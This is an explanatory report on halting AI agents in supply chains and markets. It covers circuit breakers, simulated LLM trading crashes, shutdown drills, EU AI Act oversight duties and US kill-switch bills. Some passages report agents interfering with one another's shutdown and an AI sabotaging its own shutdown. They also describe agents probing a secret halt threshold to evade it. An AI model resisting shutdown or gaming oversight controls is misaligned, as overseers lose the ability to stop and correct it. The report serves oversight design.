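A supplier that adds a one-hour clearance period may lose customers to one that confirms orders immediately. Suppose a supplier earns $1,000 a day from agents' orders and the delay would lose it a fifth of that, or $73,000 a year. If the clearance period prevents one failure a year that would cost the supplier $50,000, the supplier is better off without the delay. If every supplier had the same clearance period, none would lose business to faster rivals and each would save the $50,000. But any supplier that then dropped the delay could win customers from the others, so voluntary agreements may not last.

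Counting only the supplier's losses also understates the benefit of a delay, since much of the protection goes to the retailer. The New York Stock Exchange had a similar problem in 2010, when its slowdown in trading sent sellers to exchanges that hadn't slowed down. A marketplace could solve this by requiring the delay for everyone, although traders might then move to a marketplace without one.

This argument is weaker for detergent than for shares. The loss of a fifth of the orders is an invented figure, and the real loss could be close to zero if the shops don't need the goods that day. Some buyers might prefer the slower supplier, just as some travellers pay more for a refundable ticket. A lot depends on how buyers instruct their agents, because an agent told to accept the first confirmation will avoid the slower supplier even if nobody at the retailer minds the hour's delay.

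### Secret thresholds

If a marketplace keeps its halt threshold secret, agents will find it harder to stay just below the threshold or to rush their orders in before a halt. But an honest buyer then can't tell whether a large seasonal order will stop its agent, and a supplier can't plan for that risk.

A secret threshold may not stay secret for long. If it is between one and 1,000 orders an hour, an agent can find it in about ten tries by halving the range each time. Some of those tries would trigger a halt, which should alert the marketplace.

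A reasonable compromise is for the marketplace to publish what it measures, how long a halt lasts and whom to call, but not the exact threshold that triggers a halt. Companies could announce large orders in advance, and an outside auditor could check that the marketplace applies the same threshold to everyone. Buyers still couldn't fully predict halts, but they would know what to do when one happened.

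### A button that stops everyone

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that refineries and chemical plants already use emergency shutdown systems, which halt a process when they detect dangerous conditions.

A refinery is easier to stop safely than a supply chain, because it usually has one operator and engineers can define a safe state for it in advance. Companies in a supply chain may disagree about what is safe. For example, stopping all payments protects a retailer that has ordered too much, but it leaves a supplier unpaid for goods it has already shipped.

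Feldgoise and colleagues look at possible off switches at each layer of the technology behind an AI system. The layer matters to a retailer because a switch at its model provider could also stop thousands of other customers' agents. IT Brew raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT has the authority to use the switch when AI is built into business software. The companies need to settle this in their contracts, along with who is legally responsible for the stop.

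A system that can halt every company's agents is also a target for attackers. An opinion article in CyberScoop raises this objection to the AI Kill Switch Act, a proposed American law that would require leading AI developers to maintain the ability to force their systems offline. The article argues that the law would build a point of failure into the technology. The objection applies equally to a marketplace, where someone who stole access to the general pause could stop every buyer and supplier at once. A mistake by the marketplace's own staff could do the same.

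The marketplace could require two people to approve a general pause, but this would make the pause slower. If each of two managers has a 90% chance of answering within five minutes, independently of the other, the chance that both do is only 81%. With three managers, any two of whom can approve the pause, the chance of getting two answers in that time rises to about 97%. One person should still be enough to halt a single agent, since halting one agent by mistake does much less damage.

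A general pause could also end automatically after an hour unless the managers renew it, so that a stolen or mistaken command can't keep everyone offline indefinitely. The halt on the faulty agent should stay in place until someone finds the cause.

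## Testing the stops before relying on them

The retailer may not discover that a circuit breaker is disconnected, or that a supplier's emergency number is out of date, until it needs them. It can find many of these faults earlier by testing its automatic limits in software and having its staff practise a stop. A simulation can also show what happens when hundreds of agents react to the same event, which is hard to predict from tests of one agent.

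Wang and Saxena used their simulated share market, where a single fake headline could cause a crash, to compare several kinds of automatic stop.

### How the simulated agents traded

The researchers first measured how three language models trade: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model received 108 market descriptions, each presented three times, and had to buy, sell or hold. In every description, the model owned 300 shares, which it had either just bought or was holding at a 3% loss. The share price had moved between −6% and +6% in the past five minutes. Half of the descriptions included an unsourced report that the authorities were investigating the company's accounts.

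DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the report, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold all 300 shares. Without the report, Luna never traded, DeepSeek usually sold after a 6% fall if it was already losing money, and Gemini often bought after a fall but sometimes sold once it had a loss.

The simulated agents followed these measured probabilities instead of querying a model for each decision. Up to 800 of them traded a single stock, priced at $100, for one hour. Each agent made a decision every 240 seconds, and their decision times were staggered. Wang and Saxena chose that interval after timing TradingAgents, a popular open-source system in which several AI agents debate each trade. Even its fastest configuration typically took more than four minutes to decide, while high-frequency traders take less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

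The market then received one of three shocks. Without agents, the fake headline lowered the price by 0.1%. An automated sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowered it by 2.6%. A sale of 220,000 shares over five minutes lowered it by 9.2%, roughly the size of the 2010 flash crash.

### Why slow agents can crash a market

Wang and Saxena counted any fall of at least 5% as a flash crash. After a fake headline, 100 DeepSeek agents caused a flash crash in 2% of runs, 150 agents in 30% of runs, and 200 agents in 92%. With 300 agents, every run had a flash crash, whichever model they followed.

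The DeepSeek agents also made the other shocks worse. With 300 of them in the market, the smaller sale became a flash crash in 94% of runs. With 400, the larger sale pushed the price down by 17.3% instead of 9.2%. Luna's agents added nothing to either sale because they ignored price changes.

How far the price falls depends on how many shares reach the market each second, not on how quickly any one agent thinks. The simulated bargain hunters buy 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price is below $100. The ten-minute sale releases 200 shares a second, so the price has to fall by about $2.50 before the buyers can keep up. The 400 agents together own the same number of shares, 120,000, but nearly all of them sell within one four-minute decision cycle after the headline. They sell about 470 shares a second, so by the same calculation the price should fall by nearly $6.

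It actually fell by 9.6% on average. The agents sold their shares in blocks of 300, and the market became thinner as the price grew more volatile. When each agent split its sale into four smaller orders, 200 agents no longer caused a crash, but 400 still did.

Faster agents made the price fall further. When 400 DeepSeek agents decided every 60 seconds, the larger sale lowered the price by 35.9%, because the agents sold as the price fell, before buyers could absorb the drop. A company that speeds up its agents to react to trouble sooner may therefore make the trouble worse.

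Spreading decisions out over time helps. When each agent had its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of headline runs, although 600 still crashed it in 97%. The retailer could cheaply do the same by having its 20 purchasing agents read the stock file at different times of the morning. Staff might then catch a faulty file after three agents had used it instead of 20.

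### Freezing, halting and selling

Wang and Saxena tested four kinds of protection:

- **Freeze:** A simple rule, which doesn't consult a language model, blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes when the price falls unusually far within a minute.
- **Hard limits:** No agent may own more than 300 shares, and any agent that has lost 3% must stop trading.
- **Source check:** An agent may act on a headline only if a second source confirms it.
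- **Exchange pause:** The market follows the American "limit up-limit down" rule for large companies' shares.

The table gives the average deepest fall in price with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Protection | Fake headline | Smaller sale | Larger sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No agents in the market** | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| **Agents, no protection** | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| **Exchange pause** | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
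| **Source check** | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| **Hard limits** | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| **Freeze** | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| **Freeze and hard limits** | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The freeze and hard limits together removed nearly all the damage the agents added. They couldn't prevent the original 9.2% fall, because the selling that caused it came from outside.

The exchange pause did not start in any of 300 runs with the fake headline. Its price band follows the average price over the last five minutes. The agents sold over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price. Thinly traded shares like the simulated one usually have a wider band, which would make a pause even less likely.

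The source check worked perfectly against the headline but did nothing against the two sales, where the agents were reacting to prices. It also has to work for nearly every agent. When it failed for half of the 400 agents, the headline still crashed the market in at least 88% of runs.

The clearest lesson is that a limit can spread a failure if it makes agents sell when they reach it. The hard limits stop an agent that has lost 3% without selling its shares. Wang and Saxena also tried a stop-loss, which sells the shares at the same point. With the stop-loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The first sales lowered the price, which pushed other agents past their own 3% limits, and their sales did the same to the next group. Adding the freeze didn't protect the market from the larger sale, because the stop-loss orders bypassed it.

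Halting didn't trap investors in a falling share either. When the company's true value fell by 8%, unprotected agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and the agents' owners did worse than if they had kept their shares. With the freeze and hard limits, the price settled almost exactly at the new value.

A retailer can also make the stop-loss mistake. Suppose its system automatically resells surplus detergent when the warehouse is too full. If a faulty forecast overfills the warehouses of 50 retailers with this rule, they will all sell at once and flood the market. It is safer for the limit to stop new orders and let a person decide what to do with the surplus.

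### The price of the freeze

The freeze also stopped trading when nothing was wrong. In an hour without a shock, it halted 400 DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times and 400 Gemini agents an average of 2.4 times. Since each freeze lasts ten minutes, the Gemini agents could be idle for 24 minutes an hour. Luna's agents had no false halts, but only because they don't trade without a headline.

The agents' own trades trigger these halts. In a calm market, random noise moves the price by only about a cent a second, but one sale of 300 shares moves it by 12 cents, so a few trades close together can look like the start of a crash. A looser threshold reduced the false halts to 0.2 an hour for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini. Combined with the hard limits, it still kept every fall within 1.5 percentage points of the level without agents.

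Even 1.5 false halts an hour would be too many for most businesses, and staff would probably switch the freeze off within a week. The company would have to raise the threshold further or change how the agents trade, then run the simulation again.

### How far to trust the simulation

The simulation covers one share for one hour. Its agents are very simple and share only two features with the published designs, a language model that makes each decision and a slow decision cycle. The number of agents needed for a crash also depends on the market. It took about 1,500 agents to cause one in a market five times as deep. That is only about 1% of the agentic accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, but all 1,500 would have to trade the same share in the same way.

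The measured trading habits are another weak point, because the probabilities for each market situation come from just nine answers. Wang and Saxena tested how much this mattered by repeatedly redrawing the nine answers at random. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the larger sale still lowered the price by 15.8% to 18.1%. But the share of runs in which the smaller sale led to a crash ranged from 40% to 100% with 300 DeepSeek agents, and from 0% to 100% with 800 Gemini agents, so the Gemini result is close to useless as a forecast.

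The main result has much stronger support. In a separate check, Luna made each agent's decision live, after seeing prices that the other agents had already moved. With 200 agents, nine of ten runs crashed, the same as in the main simulation.

The two sales also end within ten minutes, the length of a freeze. But a retailer's faulty stock file would still be there when its agents restarted, so the success of a ten-minute freeze in this market does not justify restarting a purchasing agent on a timer.

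Nobody appears to have replicated the experiment or published a reply to it. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, followed it with a study of how single agents respond to false news, but this study isn't an independent check and doesn't measure the effect on a market.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) provides the best outside support for the main idea, that agents do harm by acting alike. In its simulated market, AI traders with accurate information kept the price closer to its true value than random traders did. When every AI trader read the same comments claiming the share was overvalued, pricing errors were five to seven times the baseline. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value, and each condition had only three runs, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

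Other simulated markets give mixed results. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), most AI traders kept prices near the true value. In *Machine Spirits* (2026), some models drove the price up to 14.9 times the true value, but prices stayed close to it in markets made up of one frontier model. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports severe bubbles with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and almost none with the newer Llama 3.3 70B. A company should therefore repeat its tests whenever it changes the model, even if the supplier describes the change as a minor upgrade.

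### Checking that the stop exists

The first test is whether the stop exists. Wang and Saxena compared published designs for trading agents with their code. The paper on one of them, QuantAgent, describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but the released code contains neither. None of the seven code releases they examined enforced a stop-loss or a position limit outside the language model. These are research prototypes that can't place real orders, but a retailer that buys agent software could also find that it lacks a stop described in the brochure.

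The retailer can test the breaker by sending dummy orders through its real ordering software. If the threshold is 15 orders in half an hour, the 15th order should trip the breaker. The retailer should also confirm that the agent can't place a 16th, and repeat the test after every software update.

The retailer needs new faults to test how the agent itself responds, because the model may recognise famous ones. Wang and Saxena showed Gemini a false report of explosions at the White House, which hackers had posted on the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013. Gemini sold in 28% of cases, and most of its other replies mentioned the hack or called the report a hoax. When the researchers replaced "Barack Obama" with "the President", Gemini sold in 96% of cases. A test with the original wording would have made the agent look far more sceptical than it was.

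### A drill for the people

Software tests don't cover what the staff do. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which a company tells an agent to stop, then checks that it is inactive and has no access to any system. The company should run the drill while several agents are working together.

Agents may interfere with each other's shutdown, so a stop that relies on their cooperation needs testing. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* describes a study of 17 models in which this interference happened in 38.3% of test runs with several agents, compared with 8.4% of control runs. The rate could be much lower in ordinary business.

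For its own drill, the retailer can invent a product, "test detergent", which the supplier and the carrier handle in test accounts and never ship. It gives the purchasing agent a stock file that always lists this product as out of stock, and limits the agent to one test order every ten minutes. Six extra orders an hour would usually take days to trip the breaker, so the breaker can stay on while the staff try to notice the fault themselves. One manager at each company should know about the drill and be able to end it if a real problem comes up.

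The result might look like this:

| Time | Event | Minutes since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| **2:00 a.m.** | The agent places the first wrong order | – |
| **2:12** | The monitor flags it | 12 |
| **2:26** | The buyer on call sees the alert | 14 |
| **2:41** | She knows which agent is at fault and why | 15 |
| **2:44** | She decides to stop it | 3 |
| **2:46** | She halts the agent | 2 |
| **3:31** | The carrier's system makes its last test booking | 45 |

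The full time is 91 minutes. If the retailer stopped timing when the buyer halted the agent, it would record 46 minutes and miss the 45 that the carrier's system spent working through orders it had already received. The retailer should ask the carrier for a way to put bookings on hold.

### Checking what is still running

Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, suggests testing a stop command by deliberately leaving some of an agent's actions unfinished, such as a message to a vendor and a change to a customer's account. An employee withdraws the agent's permission halfway through. Tsipursky doesn't accept a green light on a dashboard as proof, so someone then checks independently that the queued actions have stopped, the agent's credentials no longer work, any tasks it delegated have ended and the logs have recorded it all.

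Unfinished actions are easy to overlook. *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (2026) mentions that 133 orders remained open in 46 accounts after a pause in one group of trading agents. Such orders stay open until they go through or someone cancels them, so pausing the agents could not remove them.

The retailer should ask the supplier, the carrier and the bank for their own lists of test orders, bookings and payments. It should ask just after the stop and again the next day, because a delayed task may start overnight. It should also try to place an order with the agent's old password.

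### Surprise, practice and restart

Staff who expect a drill will respond faster than usual, so at least some drills should come without warning, at night and on weekends. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, asks companies whether anyone would be paged within the hour on a Saturday. It also asks when they last replaced all their passwords and keys "for real rather than on paper".

Surprise drills may lead staff to assume that every alarm is a drill, so the people on duty should treat each one as real until the manager in charge tells them otherwise.

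The drill should continue until the agent is running normally again. The retailer can make the restart harder by leaving the false stock figure in a backup copy. If the buyer reloads that copy, test detergent will appear among the first orders she has to approve. Approving it would show that she is not really checking the orders. The retailer should also time the restart.

If 12 monthly drills in a row succeed, the retailer can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 22% of stops would fail. The full drill is therefore more useful for finding faults than for calculating a failure rate. The retailer can test easier steps more often. For example, if it sent a test page to the person on call every week for a year without a failure, the limit for the paging step would fall to about 6%.

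A company can find some faults in its stops by discussing them in a meeting. Financial Express also reports an analysis of 1,213 AI incidents, about 80% of which had no usable stop. In four out of five of those, the missing part was legal rather than technical. The retailer can look for such gaps by asking its managers who may halt the agents at 3 a.m. and which contract clause lets them put a supplier's trucks on hold. But a discussion can't show how fast people would act. *Responding to the Unknown*, the Institute for Security and Technology's account of a simulated AI crisis, concluded that current ways of responding may not suit the speed and ambiguity of such threats.

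### Testing with other companies

The retailer's and the supplier's stops could each pass their own company's drills and still fail when they have to work together. For example, the retailer might cancel by order number while the supplier's system accepts cancellations only by booking number, so the trucks would leave despite the cancellation. A joint test would expose this mismatch the first time someone tried to cancel.

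Reid and colleagues discuss compulsory joint testing and a shared test environment. They consider it less valid for a company to test against its own stand-ins for other companies' agents. A retailer that simulates a supplier's agent will make it behave as the retailer expects, so the test can't reveal where the real agent behaves differently.

A shared test environment would also save work. If each of 20 retailers tested separately with each of 20 suppliers, they would need 400 tests. In a shared environment, each of the 40 companies would connect only once, although they would still have to choose which combinations to run.

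Joint tests seem to be rare, perhaps mainly because companies still seldom connect their agents deliberately. There are other likely obstacles. A test can reveal a company's prices, suppliers and weaknesses to a business partner that may also work with its competitors. Each company pays for its own engineers, while much of the benefit goes to the others. The companies also have to agree on who pays if a test order turns into a real delivery. The result may be out of date within weeks, because either side can change its model without telling the other.

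Governments have tested AI together, but their published joint exercises examined models, not the connections between companies' working agents. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) counts three such exercises by an international network of AI safety institutes, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The third covered AI agents and looked at leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. According to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), its main aim was to work out how to test agents, and the results were secondary.

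The retailer and its largest supplier could run a test order twice a year. The retailer would place the order, phone the supplier's emergency contact, ask for a hold and then cancel the order, while both companies recorded the time of each step. A marketplace could require each company to complete a similar test before joining, and again whenever it changes its agent's model.

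## Judging whether an automatic stop meets a legal duty of human oversight

A circuit breaker that passes every test will stop the purchasing agent, but it may not satisfy laws that require people to oversee an AI system. The most prominent of these laws is the European Union's AI Act. Its Article 14 covers human oversight and applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk.

### What Article 14 requires

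The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively during use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes amendments up to July 2026, lists five things that overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The retailer's breaker, which halts the agent at 15 orders in half an hour, would help overseers do some of these.

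| What overseers must be able to do | What the breaker contributes | What a person still needs |
|---|---|---|
| **Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults** | An alert when orders surge | Training, and a view of the agent's orders |
| **Stay aware that people tend to trust a machine's output too much** | Nothing, and a breaker that rarely trips may add to the trust | Practice with planted wrong orders |
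| **Interpret the output correctly** | A list of the orders that tripped it | The real stock figures, for comparison |
| **Disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation** | It blocks further orders but reverses none | Authority and a way to cancel a single order |
| **Intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure** | It halts the agent without waiting for anyone | A manual control that works even when the order count looks normal |

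Article 14 sets no time limit for noticing a fault or pressing the stop button. It requires only that oversight be effective and match the system's risks, autonomy and context. One way to judge effectiveness is to compare how long it takes to stop the system with how long the fault takes to cause harm. By that test, a button that staff reach after 40 minutes may be adequate for a single faulty agent but not for the doubling chain. This is an inference from the article's wording, and no court has tested it because the duty does not apply yet.

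The phrase "safe state" is also harder to apply to an agent than to a machine, because trucks may still be on their way after the agent stops.

Article 26 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) also requires a company that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A night-shift employee who can see the alarm but has to ring a manager for permission to stop the agent would probably lack the necessary authority.

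### Which chains are high-risk

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts.

The list of high-risk uses concentrates on those that can harm people's safety or rights, such as screening job applicants, judging whether a person can have a loan, and controlling the safety of water or electricity supplies. It does not include buying detergent, booking freight, paying suppliers or trading shares, so most of the chains discussed so far fall outside Article 14, however fast they can lose money. A listed system may also not count as high-risk if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task, but this exception does not apply if it profiles people.

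One company in a chain may therefore have the duty while its partners don't. The carrier's agent is outside the class if it only books trucks, but probably inside if it also assigns jobs to drivers based on their past behaviour, because the list covers allocating work on that basis. The carrier would then need an overseer for its agent, but because Article 14 deals with one system at a time, the overseer would have no power over the retailer's agent, whose orders create the work.

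### How trading rules divide the work

Trading algorithms act much faster than purchasing agents, and regulators have written more specific rules for them. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) covers investment firms that trade by algorithm, and Britain kept a version after leaving the EU.

Some of its controls work without a person. Article 15 requires firms to block orders outside set price limits or above a maximum value or volume, and to cap the number of messages they send to an exchange. It also requires a limit on how many times a trading strategy can repeat. At that limit, the system switches off automatically until a designated member of staff turns it back on, much like the retailer's breaker.

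Other articles assign jobs to people. Article 5, which the FCA's *Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017) reproduces for British firms, requires a person designated by senior management to authorise a new algorithm before the firm uses it. The FCA's *Article 16 Real-time monitoring* (2017) requires both the trader in charge of an algorithm and a separate risk control function to monitor it in real time whenever the firm is sending orders.

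Article 12 requires a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders on every exchange. Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality* also requires the firm to be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for the orders. That information could have helped Knight Capital's staff in 2012.

The EU regulation requires software to send an alert within five seconds of the event. The firm must then act "as soon as possible", but the regulation sets no time limit for this human response, even though trading is the fastest of these businesses. Firms must also test periodically whether staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency, including outside trading hours. Given how many of OpenAI's alarms fell on weekends, that test may be more useful to a retailer than the five-second limit.

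The American equivalent is SEC Rule 15c3-5, the rule that Knight broke. It requires brokers to automatically reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, are outside reasonable limits on price or size, or look like duplicates. With few exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control over these safeguards. It must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply. The rule sets no deadline for a human response and doesn't mention a kill switch.

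The rules for individual firms would still miss a failure made up of many small contributions. A companion EU regulation covers exchanges. According to the FCA's *Article 12 General monitoring obligations*, an exchange must limit the rate of incoming orders and monitor its members' orders both individually and together, again with alerts within five seconds. Of the rules discussed here, this comes closest to overseeing several companies' algorithms at once. It works because every order passes through the exchange. Agents' actions would pass through a similar central point in a marketplace, but not in an open environment.

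### Is an automatic stop human oversight?

The case for counting an automatic stop as human oversight is that people made the important decisions in advance. They chose the threshold, tested it and decided who may restart the agent. Article 14 expressly allows oversight measures that the provider builds into the system. It requires human approval before action only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Since the lawmakers required approval there, they presumably chose not to require it elsewhere. When a failure is too fast for people to stop, an automatic limit may be the only way to preserve the overseer's chance to intervene.

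The argument that an automatic stop does not meet the duty relies on the same article, which requires that people be able to oversee the system while it is in use and override it "in any particular situation". A manager who set a threshold in March has made no decision about a strange order in November. A breaker also reacts only to what it measures. If the carrier's agent gives the worst shifts to drivers who once called in sick, but works at a normal pace and within its budget, no limit trips. This is the kind of harm the high-risk list exists to prevent, and only a person who looks at the assignments and has the power to change them can correct it.

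An automatic stop can't provide all of the oversight, as the objection says. Three of the five abilities in Article 14 concern what a person knows or understands, and an automatic stop can't replace that knowledge or understanding. But nothing in the article counts against using one alongside other measures, and it is hard to see how oversight of fast failures could be effective without one.

Adding a person doesn't guarantee that the system meets the duty either. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a warning that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea, when overseers often can't tell how a model reached its result. Reviewers may also approve orders out of habit.

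### The retailer at night

Suppose Article 14 did cover the purchasing agent. The breaker trips at 10 p.m., and the agent stays off until staff arrive at 8 a.m. and read the orders. The retailer could reasonably claim that its staff oversee the agent, because the halt lasts until a person makes a decision.

The arrangement is weakest on a night when the breaker doesn't trip. If the agent places a single order for 40,000 bottles at 10 p.m. and nobody is on call, no one can override it until morning. The retailer could pay someone to be on call, with access to the orders and authority to cancel them. A cheaper option would be to let the agent order only while someone is on duty, following the trading rules, which tie monitoring to the hours when a firm sends orders.

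With either arrangement, the two views of oversight would lead to nearly the same verdict. They could still differ on whether the person on call has to watch the orders or may wait for an alert. Article 14 requires that she be able to monitor the system "duly", which could mean either. An alert is probably enough for failures that the monitor can detect, but someone should also read a sample of ordinary orders, because the monitor will miss some faults.

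The retailer would also need evidence, so it should keep the loss calculation behind each threshold, the name of the person who approved it, the on-call rota and the results of its drills, including poor results. A record showing that a stop took 91 minutes and that the retailer then lowered the spending cap is better evidence of oversight than a policy stating that a human is always in control.

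### The American kill-switch bills

Proposals in the US Congress deal more directly with stopping AI, but mostly with stopping a model rather than a chain of transactions. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack. The draft is dated 13 July, so work on it had begun before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible.

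The bill covers companies that offer an AI system to others, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year and developed it using computing power worth more than $100 million. They would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users and shut the system down completely. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so after a "covered incident", such as an AI system sabotaging its own shutdown, or unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order, since the government would not get a switch.

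The bill would give companies 15 days to report an incident and 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, and would give the department five days to reply. It sets no deadline for the stop itself. The phrase "as soon as practicable" applies to saving the model and its records, notifying users and confirming that the company has carried out the order.

The department would also have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before giving an order. The consultation would probably take longer than the retailer's doubling chain needs to do serious harm. A real chain would also run out of money long before its losses reached the bill's $100 million.

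The bill wouldn't cover the retailer, but it might cover the company that supplies the retailer's model. That company would have to be able to suspend a "use pattern" as well as a single account, so it could in principle stop similar agents at many of its customers. It couldn't stop a supplier's agent that ran on another company's model, or cancel a truck. Because the bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the question of whether it would cover a case like Hugging Face, which began in one of OpenAI's tests.

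Senator John Kennedy's simpler AI Emergency Button Act would require developers of advanced AI to install a shutdown mechanism and would leave its use to them, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, blocked the request. Paul objected that an open-ended duty might reach search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks instead. Press accounts of the bill mention no time limit for using the mechanism.

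A third proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, is more relevant to companies whose agents trade with one another. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards for tracking agents, verifying who built and runs them, monitoring them in real time and revoking their access (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). A supplier that could look up who runs a misbehaving agent would at least know whom to contact. Giella also reports that Bill Gates considers the shutdown debate misguided and would rather make monitoring mandatory. OpenAI's experience in July partly supports him, since its staff could stop the agents but took days to learn what the agents had done.

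None of these bills had become law by the end of November 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted a vote before the current Congress ends on 3 January, after which its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Lieu will join the House leadership, which improves the bill's chances of reaching a vote. But President Trump threatened before the election to veto Democratic legislation. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any new AI law as uncertain under a divided government.
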